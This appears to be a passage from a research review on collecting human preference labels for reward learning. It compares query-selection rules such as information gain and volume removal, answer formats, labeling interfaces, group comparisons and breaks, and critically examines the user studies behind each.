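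There is almost as little evidence on the number of answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a larger choice set can cause fatigue and raise mental demands, but presents this as a design consideration, not an experimental finding. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries each saw four answers to each of 20 prompts, so the study can't show whether two answers would have produced better judgements.

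That study does show that extra answers may add little variety. Four answers sampled from one model in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Four near-copies give a labeler twice as much to read as two answers, but the developer may learn hardly anything more from them.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a randomized test of the number of answers shown. The study divided 360 people among six screens for judging text summaries and color-adjusted images. People rated one item, chose between two, rated several, or ranked several in one of three ways. Ou and colleagues recommend showing several items and letting people indicate how far apart they are. Most of the screens differed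 in both the form of the answer and the number of items, so the two effects are hard to separate. The cleanest comparison is between rating one item and rating several. Participants were steering a system toward results they liked, so a preference for one screen over another might not hold for labelers who apply a client's rules all day.

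## User studies of algorithms that choose easier questions

Developers can also save labelers effort by choosing queries more carefully. In active query selection, a program estimates how much the reward model would learn from each of many possible queries, then shows the labeler the most informative one. If it chooses well, people answer fewer queries and have less time to tire. Researchers have mostly tested the idea on robots and simulated cars. In these tests, people watch two short recordings of a machine moving, called trajectories, and pick the better one.

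### Why the most uncertain query can be the worst

A simple rule is to ask the query whose answer the reward model is least able to predict. But a model can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose a chatbot has answered the egg question with "Seven minutes" and with a long paragraph on egg sizes and fridge temperatures. A model that hasn't learned whether people like brevity may give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, even though most labelers would choose between them easily. It will also give 50% each to "Seven minutes" and "About seven minutes", because the two answers are almost the same.

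Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish randomness in people's answers from the model's uncertainty about what people want. More labels can reduce only the model's uncertainty. They warn that a popular rule for choosing queries, based on average entropy (a measure of unpredictability), may be unsuitable because it measures the randomness in people's answers.

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), a program picked the queries on which several reward models disagreed most. The two options in a query often looked identical to the people judging them, so the researchers added a skip button and chose more queries at random.

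*DAPPER* (2025) measured how often people can't tell two robot behaviors apart. The researchers gave participants a target, so one behavior in each pair was correct. When the behaviors were most alike, participants called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. They were right on more than 80% of the pairs they did judge. If they had been right on exactly 80% of those pairs and guessed at random on the rest, their overall accuracy would have been about 62%.

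### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed a rule that takes the person's difficulty into account. It scores each query by its information gain:

information gain = the model's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own expected uncertainty

A good query has an answer that is obvious to the person but that the model can't predict, so the model's uncertainty is high and the person's is low. The person's uncertainty is high when the choice would be close to a coin toss even for someone who knows what they want.

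Both quantities are measured in bits. A choice with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* has an uncertainty of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person wants a fast robot or that they want a slow one. If someone who wants a fast robot would pick option A 95% of the time and someone who wants a slow one would pick it 5% of the time, the model assigns A a probability of 50%, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The person's uncertainty is 0.29 bits under either hypothesis, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

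The rule that Bıyık and colleagues wanted to replace, volume removal, picks the query whose answer should rule out the most hypotheses. For two options, its score is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the model's average probability that the person picks A. This score ignores why the model is unsure:

| Query | Chance of A if the person wants speed | Chance of A if the person wants slowness | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
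|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to the person | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Close | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Two identical options | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same answer from everyone | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 |

Volume removal can't distinguish between the first three queries, although one is worth about 25 times as much as another and the third is worthless. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with identical options always gets the highest possible volume removal score. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search for a query usually returns a different, more useful one.

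In their example, a robot has to learn how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely to be the person's favorite. With volume removal, the robot may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would split the possibilities in half, but the difference is almost impossible to judge by eye. Offering 2 and 8 splits them at the same point. If a person's satisfaction falls by one point for each meter per second away from their favorite speed, and β is 1, the close pair yields about 0.007 bits of information and the wide pair about 0.76.

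The advantage shrinks as the model learns. Once the robot has narrowed the favorite to between 4.5 and 5.5, even the best query in this example yields only about 0.06 bits. The person would pick the better speed only 62% of the time, compared with 93% for the wide pair at the start. Choosing queries by information gain therefore tends to put the easy ones first and the hard ones last, when the labeler is most tired. Accuracy would fall during such a session even if the labeler never tired. Leaving the close choices until the end may have had the same effect in the Dutch train interviews.

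### Testing the rule on simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the rule on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into baskets. For each task, they created 100 simulated users with random preferences. Information gain learned those preferences faster than volume removal in all four tasks and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. But the simulated users' mistakes followed the same formula the algorithm used to predict them, so its model of what people find hard was correct by design.

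They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. For each task, each participant answered 30 queries, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order. After every query, the participant rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

People found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also saw fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant in the driving and tossing tasks. After those two tasks, each person compared two trajectories, one based on what the program had learned from the information-gain queries and the other on what it had learned from the volume-removal queries. On average, people preferred the information-gain version (p < 0.05). This result matters more than the ease ratings because it suggests that the program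 also learned more from the easier queries.

However, volume removal is a weak baseline if the query it scores highest is a pair of identical options. In the simulations, choosing queries by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. Much of the improvement in ease may therefore come from dropping a rule that selects hard queries, and a developer who already picks queries at random might notice little difference. Kaufmann and colleagues also report that random selection has sometimes performed competitively, and that nobody yet knows which selection rule suits which situation.

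There is better evidence that information gain beats random selection for learning. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had 18 people teach a robot to serve a drink. After ten queries, the program predicted people's later answers better if it had chosen the queries by information gain instead of at random (p < 0.001). People also tended to rate the resulting robot behavior higher (p ≈ 0.05). The study didn't compare how easy the two sets of queries were.

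### When to stop asking

Even a well-chosen query may not be worth a labeler's time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give each query a cost, which could reflect how long it takes to answer or how many similar queries the person has already seen. The program subtracts this cost from the information gain, asks the query with the highest net value, and stops when the highest net value is negative. For example, if each query has a cost of 0.1 bits, the program will ask the clear query in the table, which has a net value of 0.61, but not the close one.

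Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that it is optimal to stop when no single query is informative enough to justify asking it. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a list of queries can't give more information than the sum of what each would give if asked now. If no single query is worth asking now, no list of them will be either.

This argument covers lists fixed in advance, but it can fail when the program chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to a person wanting a slow robot, and the best available query is again one that such a person answers correctly 95% of the time. The query yields 0.037 bits, so if its cost is 0.04, the rule ends the session. But the program could ask it and then ask a second query of the same kind only if the first answer is surprising, which happens about 6% of the time. This plan yields 0.062 bits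 on average, at an average cost of 0.042, so it is worthwhile. The stopping rule can therefore end a session too early when the model is confident and possibly wrong.

Choosing the costs is harder than applying the rule, because there is no obvious way to convert minutes of someone's attention into bits. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on 100 simulated users so that the program stopped when learning had leveled off, then tested it on 100 others, where it stopped at nearly the best point in all four tasks. They didn't test the stopping rule on people, for whom the cost of each question might rise as they tired.

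### "About equal", sliders and "I don't know"

Even when a program picks its queries carefully, some will offer options that are too close to choose between. Bıyık and colleagues let some of their simulated users answer "About Equal". Their formula for how often people give this answer is the Rao–Kupper tie model in different notation, with θ at about 2.7, so the simulated users called identical options equal 46% of the time.

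Adding an "About Equal" answer consistently reduced wrong choices and sped up learning. To find out why, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations but discarded every "About Equal" answer. Learning got worse in three of the four tasks and barely changed in the fourth, so the ties themselves contained useful information. This is another reason to keep ties, though real people may choose "About Equal" less consistently than the formula assumes.

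A slider lets people indicate how much better one option is. Wilde and colleagues compared a slider with a three-way choice of A, B or "About Equal", first with the 18 people mentioned above and then with 14 others. People found the three-way choice slightly but consistently easier (p < 0.01) and didn't find the slider significantly more expressive.

The program still learned more from the slider, as measured by how well it predicted ten further answers from each person (p < 0.001). But those answers were also given with the slider, which probably favored the program that had learned from it. When people rated the behavior the robot had learned, neither method was significantly better, so the easier question may have been good enough in this case.

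Sliders can also suggest more precision than people have. Wilde and colleagues used a slider that ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but they assumed from pilot trials that people's answers varied around their true preference with a standard deviation of 0.35, or more than three steps. Their main simulations had assumed 0.1, so the simulated users answered much more consistently than the real ones.

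Asking for a reason is another way to learn more from a comparison. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to choose between two ways of driving a simulated car and then say which feature had mattered most, such as speed or distance from other cars. Each of 10 students answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with the follow-up question. The students then saw pairs of new trajectories, one based on what the program had learned from each method, and chose the one from the follow-up method 74% of the time.

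That comparison favored the follow-up method, because each of its queries collected two answers instead of one. A developer would want to know how much information each method collects per minute, since ordinary comparisons could do as well if labelers answered more of them in the same time.

The follow-up question may also have made the comparisons more accurate. In a pilot with a few users, Basu and colleagues estimated β at 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for those with a follow-up. For a gap of 0.5, that increase would raise accuracy from 69% to 94%. Users said thinking about features helped them compare. But the program had also chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to judge with or without a follow-up.

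Some follow-up questions have no clear answer, so Basu and colleagues also simulated users who could say "I don't know" when the features mattered about equally. The program then used only the comparison. After 40 queries, the probability it gave to reward functions close to the true one rose from 0.6 to 0.8 (or 0.9 in another passage of the paper).

The researchers expected a further gain from having the program predict when users would say "I don't know" and choose its queries accordingly. Instead, the probability fell to 0.23, about as bad as not asking about features at all. They suspected that the prediction interacted badly with volume removal, the method the program used to select queries. These figures come from a single simulated reward function, so the failure may not occur with others. Still, a developer should test such a refinement before adding it, even if it makes the model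 of the labeler more realistic.

After a labeler chooses between chatbot responses, a developer could ask whether accuracy, length or tone decided the choice. This could help the developer find labelers who rely on length, but people don't always know their own reasons. Some of Wu's participants, for example, justified answers they had rejected.

### Keeping similar questions together

Selection rules usually score each query separately, but a query can be harder when it is unrelated to the previous one. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that standard active learning can slow people down or cause them to make more mistakes, which would undo some of its benefit. They designed a strategy that accounts for the flow of questions. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as considering how similar consecutive queries are.

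Racca and colleagues tested a strategy of choosing easier questions in a study with 26 people and a small humanoid robot. They compared it with a standard strategy, which asks about whatever the model is least sure of, and with a hybrid of the two. The researchers judged the hybrid a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they had done.

Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos point out that most research on active learning looks only at how well the learner performs. Their case study on teaching a program to connect language with the world, *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience*, concludes that active learning can make teaching a better experience.

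Grouping similar queries might mean that chatbot labelers judge several answers to one medical question before moving on to tax law, so that they read and check the background only once. But the repetition may bore them, as Hess and colleagues suspected happened in the original train study. A developer who groups queries should also give each labeler a different random order of topics, to avoid mistaking a topic's difficulty for fatigue.

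### Choosing the kind of question

A program can also choose what kind of answer to request. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds of request:

- *Showing* asks a person to demonstrate the right behavior or write the right answer.
- *Categorizing* asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one item.
- *Sorting* asks which of two items is better, which is a pairwise comparison.
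- *Evaluating* asks a person to mark the best part of an item, or the part that justifies a label.

Half of the 144 crowd workers worked on landing a simulated spacecraft, and the other half on captioning photographs. Each worker answered five questions of every kind and rated the mental effort. While answering, they also had to press a key whenever a colored circle turned pink. A slower reaction is supposed to mean that the main task is taking up more of the person's attention.

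Workers rated evaluating as the most demanding in both tasks. In the spacecraft task, they found pairwise comparisons harder than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, took longer over them and felt less confident, although developers often assume comparisons are easy. This was possibly because workers had to watch two videos instead of one. With captions, which are quick to read, effort ratings didn't differ significantly, but workers were still less confident in their comparisons.

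However, the effort involved didn't determine which kind of feedback people liked. With the spacecraft, they ranked comparisons above thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they liked flying it themselves best.

Koppol and colleagues found that showing was among the easiest ways to respond, even though it has by far the most possible responses. They had expected effort to rise with that number, which is two for a comparison of two items and 24 for a ranking of four. A huge number of possible answers needn't cause choice overload if people don't have to go through them. Someone who types a caption, for example, doesn't consider every word they know.

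The two measures of effort also disagreed. With captions, workers reacted fastest to the circle while evaluating, the kind of question they had rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that because evaluating took longer, it gave people more chances to respond to the circle. A developer who relied on only one of these measures could pick the wrong kind of question. Neither measure shows which kind produces the most accurate labels, and the study didn't measure accuracy.

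*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found in simulations that a program learned more from a demonstration than from a comparison when β was high, but less when β was low, even if β was the same for both. A careful person who demonstrates a route through a maze effectively picks it over every other route, which reveals a great deal, but a careless person may wander onto a route that reveals almost nothing. A comparison reduces this risk because the program chooses both options and can make sure that either answer is informative.

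Kaufmann and colleagues note that β might change as labelers tire, and suggest that it may be worthwhile to change the type of feedback during a session. A developer might have people write ideal answers while they are fresh and switch to comparisons later. But this is a prediction from a formula, and the simulations behind it held β constant and ignored how long each kind of answer takes or how tiring it is.

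The same work found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a program starts with two equally likely hypotheses and the labeler answers incorrectly. If the program assumes that labelers are right 95% of the time, the probability it assigns to the true hypothesis drops from 50% to 5%. If it assumes 60%, the probability drops only to 40%, and later answers can easily correct it. A constant error in β does little harm with thousands of labels, but a program that learns from five or ten queries has little chance to recover.

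Underestimating β is also a problem when the program chooses the kind of question, because it may pass over comparisons that people would answer very accurately. In a study with seven people, estimating β separately for each kind of question improved learning, most clearly when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations difficult by giving people slippery controls, so the study shows that the method can detect a large difference in difficulty, but it doesn't show that such differences are common.

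### What the algorithms assume about difficulty

All selection rules that try to ask easy questions rely on an assumption about what people find hard. In Bıyık and colleagues' rule, a query is easy if the options differ widely in reward. This is reasonable for comparing two robot speeds, but less so for comparing texts. If one of two long medical answers contains a dangerous error in its last paragraph, the answers differ enormously in quality, so the choice counts as easy under the rule. A labeler still has to read both answers in full and know enough medicine to spot the error. A developer could add a penalty for reading time, but would then need to estimate how much of the text people read.

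The assumption becomes less accurate as the labeler tires during a session. Suppose a program has measured β on a fresh labeler and chooses a query that the labeler would answer correctly 95% of the time. If fatigue has since halved β, the labeler will be correct only 81% of the time, and the query will yield 0.31 bits instead of 0.71. The program will also give the answer too much weight. It could correct for this by measuring β again later in the day, and would then choose pairs with wider gaps.

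Avoiding close pairs should have one benefit, since Wu found that wrong labels on these pairs did the most damage to a reward model. But a chatbot developer eventually needs to know which of two good answers is better, and labels on pairs with wide gaps in quality won't reveal that on their own. For close pairs, a tie button or several labelers per pair may be more useful than a better rule for selecting pairs.

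The user studies are also too small and too short to show whether easier queries prevent fatigue:

| Study | People | Queries per person | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 and 12 | 30 per task | Simulated driving and tossing; a robot arm |
| Basu and colleagues | 10 | 40 | Simulated driving |
| Wilde and colleagues | 18 and 14 | 40 and 30 | A robot serving a drink |
| Koppol and colleagues | 144 | 20 | Landing a spacecraft or captioning photographs |
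| *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* | 7 | 50 | Navigating a grid |

Having each person try every method makes small studies more sensitive, but it hides any effect the methods have on fatigue. Bıyık and colleagues mixed easy and hard queries at random, so any fatigue from the hard queries would have carried over to the easy ones that followed.

These rules are also harder to apply to language models, because no short list of features describes a good chatbot answer. The robot studies used such a list to describe what people want, with features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the program only had to learn how much weight to give each one. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that tracking every plausible reward function may take too much computation in complex settings.

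A common substitute is to train several reward models and treat each as one hypothesis. The developer can then calculate information gain from their predictions, and choose pairs on which the models confidently disagree over pairs on which they all predict even odds. But if all the models have learned from the same tired labelers, they may all be biased toward long answers. In that case, the program won't choose questions that test for this bias.

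Kaufmann and colleagues also describe double Thompson sampling, a method for chatbots by Dwaracherla and colleagues that performed well in experiments. The program draws two plausible reward models at random and shows the labeler the answer that each scores highest. The method favors good answers, so labelers waste less time on poor ones. But labelers may find it harder to choose between two good answers that are close in quality.

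Response times could help a program measure difficulty instead of assuming it. If people usually choose quickly between a brief answer and a detailed one, but slowly between two detailed ones, the program can learn to show the first kind of query more often. Slow answers are often a sign of difficulty, as the mouse-tracking and image-labeling studies suggested. But a tired labeler who has stopped reading also answers quickly, so a program that took every fast answer as a sign of an easy query would mistake hard queries for easy ones and send that labeler more of them, unless it also checked accuracy with repeated queries or known answers.

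A developer could test whether easier queries reduce fatigue by randomly assigning labelers to a full shift of queries chosen either by information gain or at random. Both groups would judge the same set of test pairs, some early in the shift and some late. If easier queries reduce fatigue, accuracy should fall less between the early and late test pairs in the information-gain group, even though its other queries will have become harder by then.

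## User studies of labeling screens, group comparisons and breaks

Labelers have to read each query no matter how carefully a program chooses it, so some researchers have tried to change the work. They have redesigned the screen, let people judge groups of items at once, or given them breaks and asked them for fewer labels. They usually report how the new method felt or how long it took, but fewer have checked whether the labels improved.

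### Long answers as lists of claims

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *DxHF*, a screen for comparing long chatbot answers. GPT-4 breaks each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, it gets four claims from a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature. Another program estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler gray. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers. Labelers can still read the full answers and can close the lists of claims.

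The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each person made five comparisons on the new screen and five on a plain one, using pairs from HH-RLHF. They agreed with the dataset's label 66.3% of the time on the new screen and 61.6% on the plain one (p = 0.03), but took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison on the new screen.

Shi and colleagues call this agreement "accuracy", but the dataset's labels contain mistakes too. If those labels were right 75% of the time and the mistakes were independent, participants' real accuracy would have risen from about 73% to 83%, twice the reported gain. The extra time also looks worthwhile. If all pairs were equally hard, a developer who took majority votes would need about half as many votes from the new screen for the same reliability. The new screen would then save time overall whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about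 17 seconds, and reading two answers of at least five sentences each usually takes longer than that.

The main weakness is that the study used only ten pairs. Although it had plenty of labelers, one or two unusual pairs could have produced much of the gain. The researchers had also removed questions that required specialist knowledge. They excluded pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 30 words, so the study can't show whether the screen stops tired people from picking the longer answer.

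The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 participants who gave less than the highest certainty rating. That would be encouraging for tired labelers, who may be less sure of their choices. But participants rated their certainty after using the screens, so the screens may have affected who was in this group.

A simulation in the same paper seems to support the idea that splitting answers into claims helps careless labelers most. A language model scored either whole answers or their separate claims, and a simulated labeler with a given β used those scores to choose between answers. Splitting helped most reliably when β was below 2, but this could be an artifact of the scoring. The paper describes a split answer's score as an average, but its formula adds up the claims' scores without dividing by their number. At β = 1, a gap of 0.1 between the scores of two whole answers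 gives a 52% chance of picking the better one. If ten claims each contribute a gap of 0.1, the total gap is 1 and the chance is 73%, even though the labeler is no more careful.

In a smaller study, 36 people tried the full screen and two reduced versions, making three comparisons with each. They found the full version the most useful. Their choices matched the dataset's labels in 72 of 108 comparisons with the full version, 71 without the connecting lines and 68 without the gray shading. These differences are too small to show that either feature improves the labels.

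Shi and colleagues didn't use a workload questionnaire. Many participants commented that the screen made it easier to find the important points, while others found it confusing or unnecessary for simple questions. One warned that people might analyze the claims without reading the answers as a whole. The researchers agree that the screen is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

The gray shading could also hide serious mistakes. Suppose an answer to "How long should I boil an egg?" gives the right time but adds that boiled eggs keep for a month without refrigeration. That claim doesn't address the question, so the program might print it in pale gray, and a tired labeler would be more likely to miss it.

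*Break It Down* (2015) found a similar tradeoff in other kinds of work. It compared large arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same tasks divided into small steps. People took longer overall with the small steps, but they did better work and had a better experience.

### Pointing out what people miss

Videos of robots can be as hard to compare as long texts. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved a can from one table to another. People struggled to decide what mattered, overlooked small collisions and got bored. Nobody spent more than 22 minutes on the task, but one person called it "incredibly tedious".

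The researchers then built a screen with buttons that jump to important moments, such as a collision or the point where the robot drops the can. Charts show when a motion is unusual, for example because the arm took a very long path. The program shows very different motions first, so that people see the range of possibilities before they face close comparisons. After every ten pairs or so, it repeats an earlier one. It praises people who give the same answer and suggests a rest to those who don't.

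In the main study, 21 people used this screen and 21 used a plain one. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats:

| | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The difference in consistency is statistically significant (p = 0.005) and fairly large. By the formula that Clayton and colleagues used for repeated survey questions, the error rate would have fallen from about 12% to 6%. But people took 39% longer, and in that extra time someone on the plain screen could have labeled about 45 more pairs.

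The new screen could have made people's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Each pair presumably appeared with the same chart every time, so people may have repeated their answer because they saw the same hint. The program also drew the repeats at random from the pairs a person had already judged, which made early pairs more likely to come up again. On the new screen, these pairs had the most obvious differences.

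The evidence on comfort is weaker. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the extra features don't affect mental effort, but with 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an increase of half a point. Their p-value of 0.042 for boredom comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The new screen changed the display, the order of the pairs and the feedback together, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

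The charts may also have changed what people wanted from the robot. Of the 21 people with the plain screen, 18 paid no attention to the robot's power use and 14 ignored the force of its grip, neither of which is visible in a video. People who saw such figures could take them into account. That is useful if the developer wants well-informed judgements, but not if the developer wants to learn what people care about without prompting.

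This session of 115 judgements is one of the longer ones in this literature, but the researchers report only each person's overall consistency, not whether it declined over time. They also did not train a reward model on the labels.

### Ten answers and no more effort

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) found no significant differences in workload when people saw one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, or ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same color. The 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, saw all three kinds of screen and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each. If reading is what tires people, ten answers should have taken more effort than one.

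Reading ten answers may still be harder than reading one. Swoopes and colleagues write that anyone who truly engaged with ten answers would have to work harder, and suggest that participants may not have read them thoroughly or that the study was too small to detect the extra effort. Participants had up to two minutes for the single answer and up to four minutes for ten answers without highlighting, which is at most 24 seconds per answer on average. They also considered the same question throughout the session and didn't have to choose an answer.

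A workload questionnaire can't show whether a screen makes reading easier or leads people to read less. If a labeler shown nine answers skims them all, they may report the same effort as with fewer answers but give worse labels.

Several participants compared the ten answers and trusted the model more when the answers agreed, but the majority can be wrong. One question was a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in the paper's example begin by naming Keira, so a labeler who went by the majority would reward the wrong answer.

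### Rankings for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking can take less work than judging every pair separately, because some pairs follow from others. In the worst case, ranking nine answers takes at least 19 comparisons instead of 36. Ranking four takes five instead of six, which saves hardly any work.

The screens may have made ranking even easier. Shi and colleagues describe one page for rating each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and another for ranking all the answers to a prompt. A labeler who had already rated the answers could sort them by rating and then compare only those with equal ratings.

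The InstructGPT researchers trained on all the pairs from a prompt together to prevent overfitting, which also saved computing. Nine answers form 36 pairs, so scoring each pair separately would mean scoring 72 answers, but when the pairs are processed together, the program scores each of the nine only once. Neither benefit relates to the labelers' effort. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that rate whether the same people would have agreed more often if they had seen only two answers at a time.

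### Labeling whole groups

*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a screen with far more than nine items. It shows 2,000 moments from a simulated robot's behavior as dots on a map, with similar moments close together. Hovering over a dot shows a picture of the robot. The user circles each of several groups of similar pictures and ranks the groups from worst to best.

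The program then treats every picture in a higher group as better than every picture in a lower one. Three groups of 20 pictures therefore produce 1,200 pairwise labels, 400 for each pair of groups. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many of these labels are largely redundant. A single mistake can also affect many labels, because a user who swaps two of the groups creates 400 wrong ones.

The researchers report that group comparisons saved a lot of human time. A simulated robot arm learned to reach a target after 1,330 seconds of labeling with groups and 3,345 seconds with single comparisons, about 2.5 times as long. A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to stand on its head after 1,800 seconds with groups and 12,489 seconds with single comparisons, about seven times as long.

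These savings were measured mostly with simulated people. The researchers tested the group method with real human input on the robot arm and on a simpler swimming robot, but not on the cheetah. They estimated how long ranking would take by timing a person over a few rounds. For single comparisons, they assumed labelers made no mistakes and took three seconds per comparison, a figure from earlier work with video clips. If people can compare two still pictures in half that time, the savings shrink to about 1.3 and 3.5 times. The simulated user of the group method also had an unrealistic advantage, because it used the true rewards to choose groups evenly spaced from bad to good.

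Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a similar idea on ten people with experience in reinforcement learning. Their screen arranges short videos of a robot in a circular chart, with similar behaviors next to each other. The user picks two groups, watches the videos side by side, moves or removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. Lines on the chart show earlier comparisons and suggest new ones.

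The program takes fewer labels from each decision than Zhang's method would. If one group has six videos and the other has four, the program creates six pairs instead of all 24. When the researchers used every pair, the robot often got stuck in mediocre behavior.

Each expert spent 21 minutes with this screen and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs, teaching a one-legged robot to hop to the right. The results were:

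| | Ordinary pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise labels collected | Baseline | 87% more |
| Wrong labels | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

If each group decision created four labels on average, the experts produced the extra labels while making only about half as many decisions as they did with ordinary pairs. The error rate was slightly lower, but because there were more labels, the group method still produced about 20 wrong ones for every 13 from ordinary pairs, along with many more correct ones.

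Group comparisons trained the robot better in seven of the ten sessions, but Kompatscher and colleagues say the study was too small to claim a significant improvement. The experts rated the group screen more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The person who taught the robot best found the group screen "more cognitively demanding" than choosing between two videos. Everyone had 30 minutes of training beforehand, which a developer would have to pay for.

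### Why a full screen need not overwhelm

Group comparison screens show many videos but give the user only two possible answers, the left group or the right one. This avoids part of the problem suggested by research on choice overload, that a screen full of videos should make people choose badly. The extra videos illustrate the two options rather than adding new ones. A user facing two groups of eight videos only has to say which group looks better, which is simpler than finding the best of 16 jams in a shop.

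Showing several examples of each option can reduce mistakes. Suppose a person's impression of each video is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the true gap between the options is also 1. With one video per side, the person picks the better side 76% of the time. With four videos per side, all equally good within a side, the errors partly cancel out and the person picks the better side 92% of the time. This assumes that the person watches all eight videos and that the errors aren't shared across videos. For example, if the person can't see the robot's feet in any of the videos, watching more of them doesn't help.

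Grouping also makes the options easier to compare. In the experiments on shoppers, large sets did the most harm when the options were complex and none stood out. A good group screen puts similar items together and contrasts clearly different groups, so people don't have to work out the structure themselves. Kompatscher and colleagues found that their chart produced groups with more uniform rewards than the kind of map Zhang's team had used.

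The user's freedom to choose may matter even more. People can ignore a confusing part of the chart, remove a video that doesn't fit, and compare only groups they feel sure about. Avoiding hard comparisons this way probably explains some of the lower error rate. In the simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues, the program discarded a comparison when the two groups' rewards overlapped too much.

Those simulations also suggest that how groups are chosen matters more than grouping itself. The researchers compared ordinary pairs, groups picked by an algorithm, and groups picked by a simulated user who explored the chart. Across six tasks, the simulated user's groups produced significantly better robots than ordinary pairs did, but they also supplied an average of 690 labels instead of 400. When every method had the same number of labels, the algorithm's groups did significantly worse than ordinary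 pairs. The simulated user's groups still did somewhat better, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). This simulated user, like Zhang's, chose groups by their true rewards, which real people can't see.

Real users may choose badly if they always pick the easiest comparison. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. If people only tell it that standing is better than lying down, it will learn to stand still. They also need to tell it that crawling forward is better than lying still.

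Chatbot answers are much harder to group this way. A person can see at a glance that a robot has fallen over, but has to read an answer to judge it. Software that groups texts by similarity might put "Boil the egg for seven minutes" in the same group as "Boil the egg for seventy minutes", since they differ by a single word. A labeler who approved the whole group would approve both. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 behaviors per round and doubt that their design would scale to language models.

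### Breaks of half a minute

Labelers may also need breaks, even with a good screen. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested very short breaks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether to merge database entries, or identified the subjects of images. Some worked without breaks, some occasionally got a comic to read, and some got a game in which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds. Each combination of task and break condition had 30 workers, 270 in all, and each worker had at least an hour of work available.

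The researchers measured how long people kept working. If their regression counts completed tasks on the usual logarithmic scale, it implies these averages:

| Task | No break | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Merging database entries | 13 | 17 | 36 |
| Identifying images | 48 | 22 | 71 |

Both breaks, the comic and the game, kept people rating articles for longer, and the comic also kept them merging database entries for longer. People quit the image task sooner when they were given the game, which Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest was a distraction from quick, easy work. The other two differences, for the game with database entries and the comic with images, could have been due to chance.

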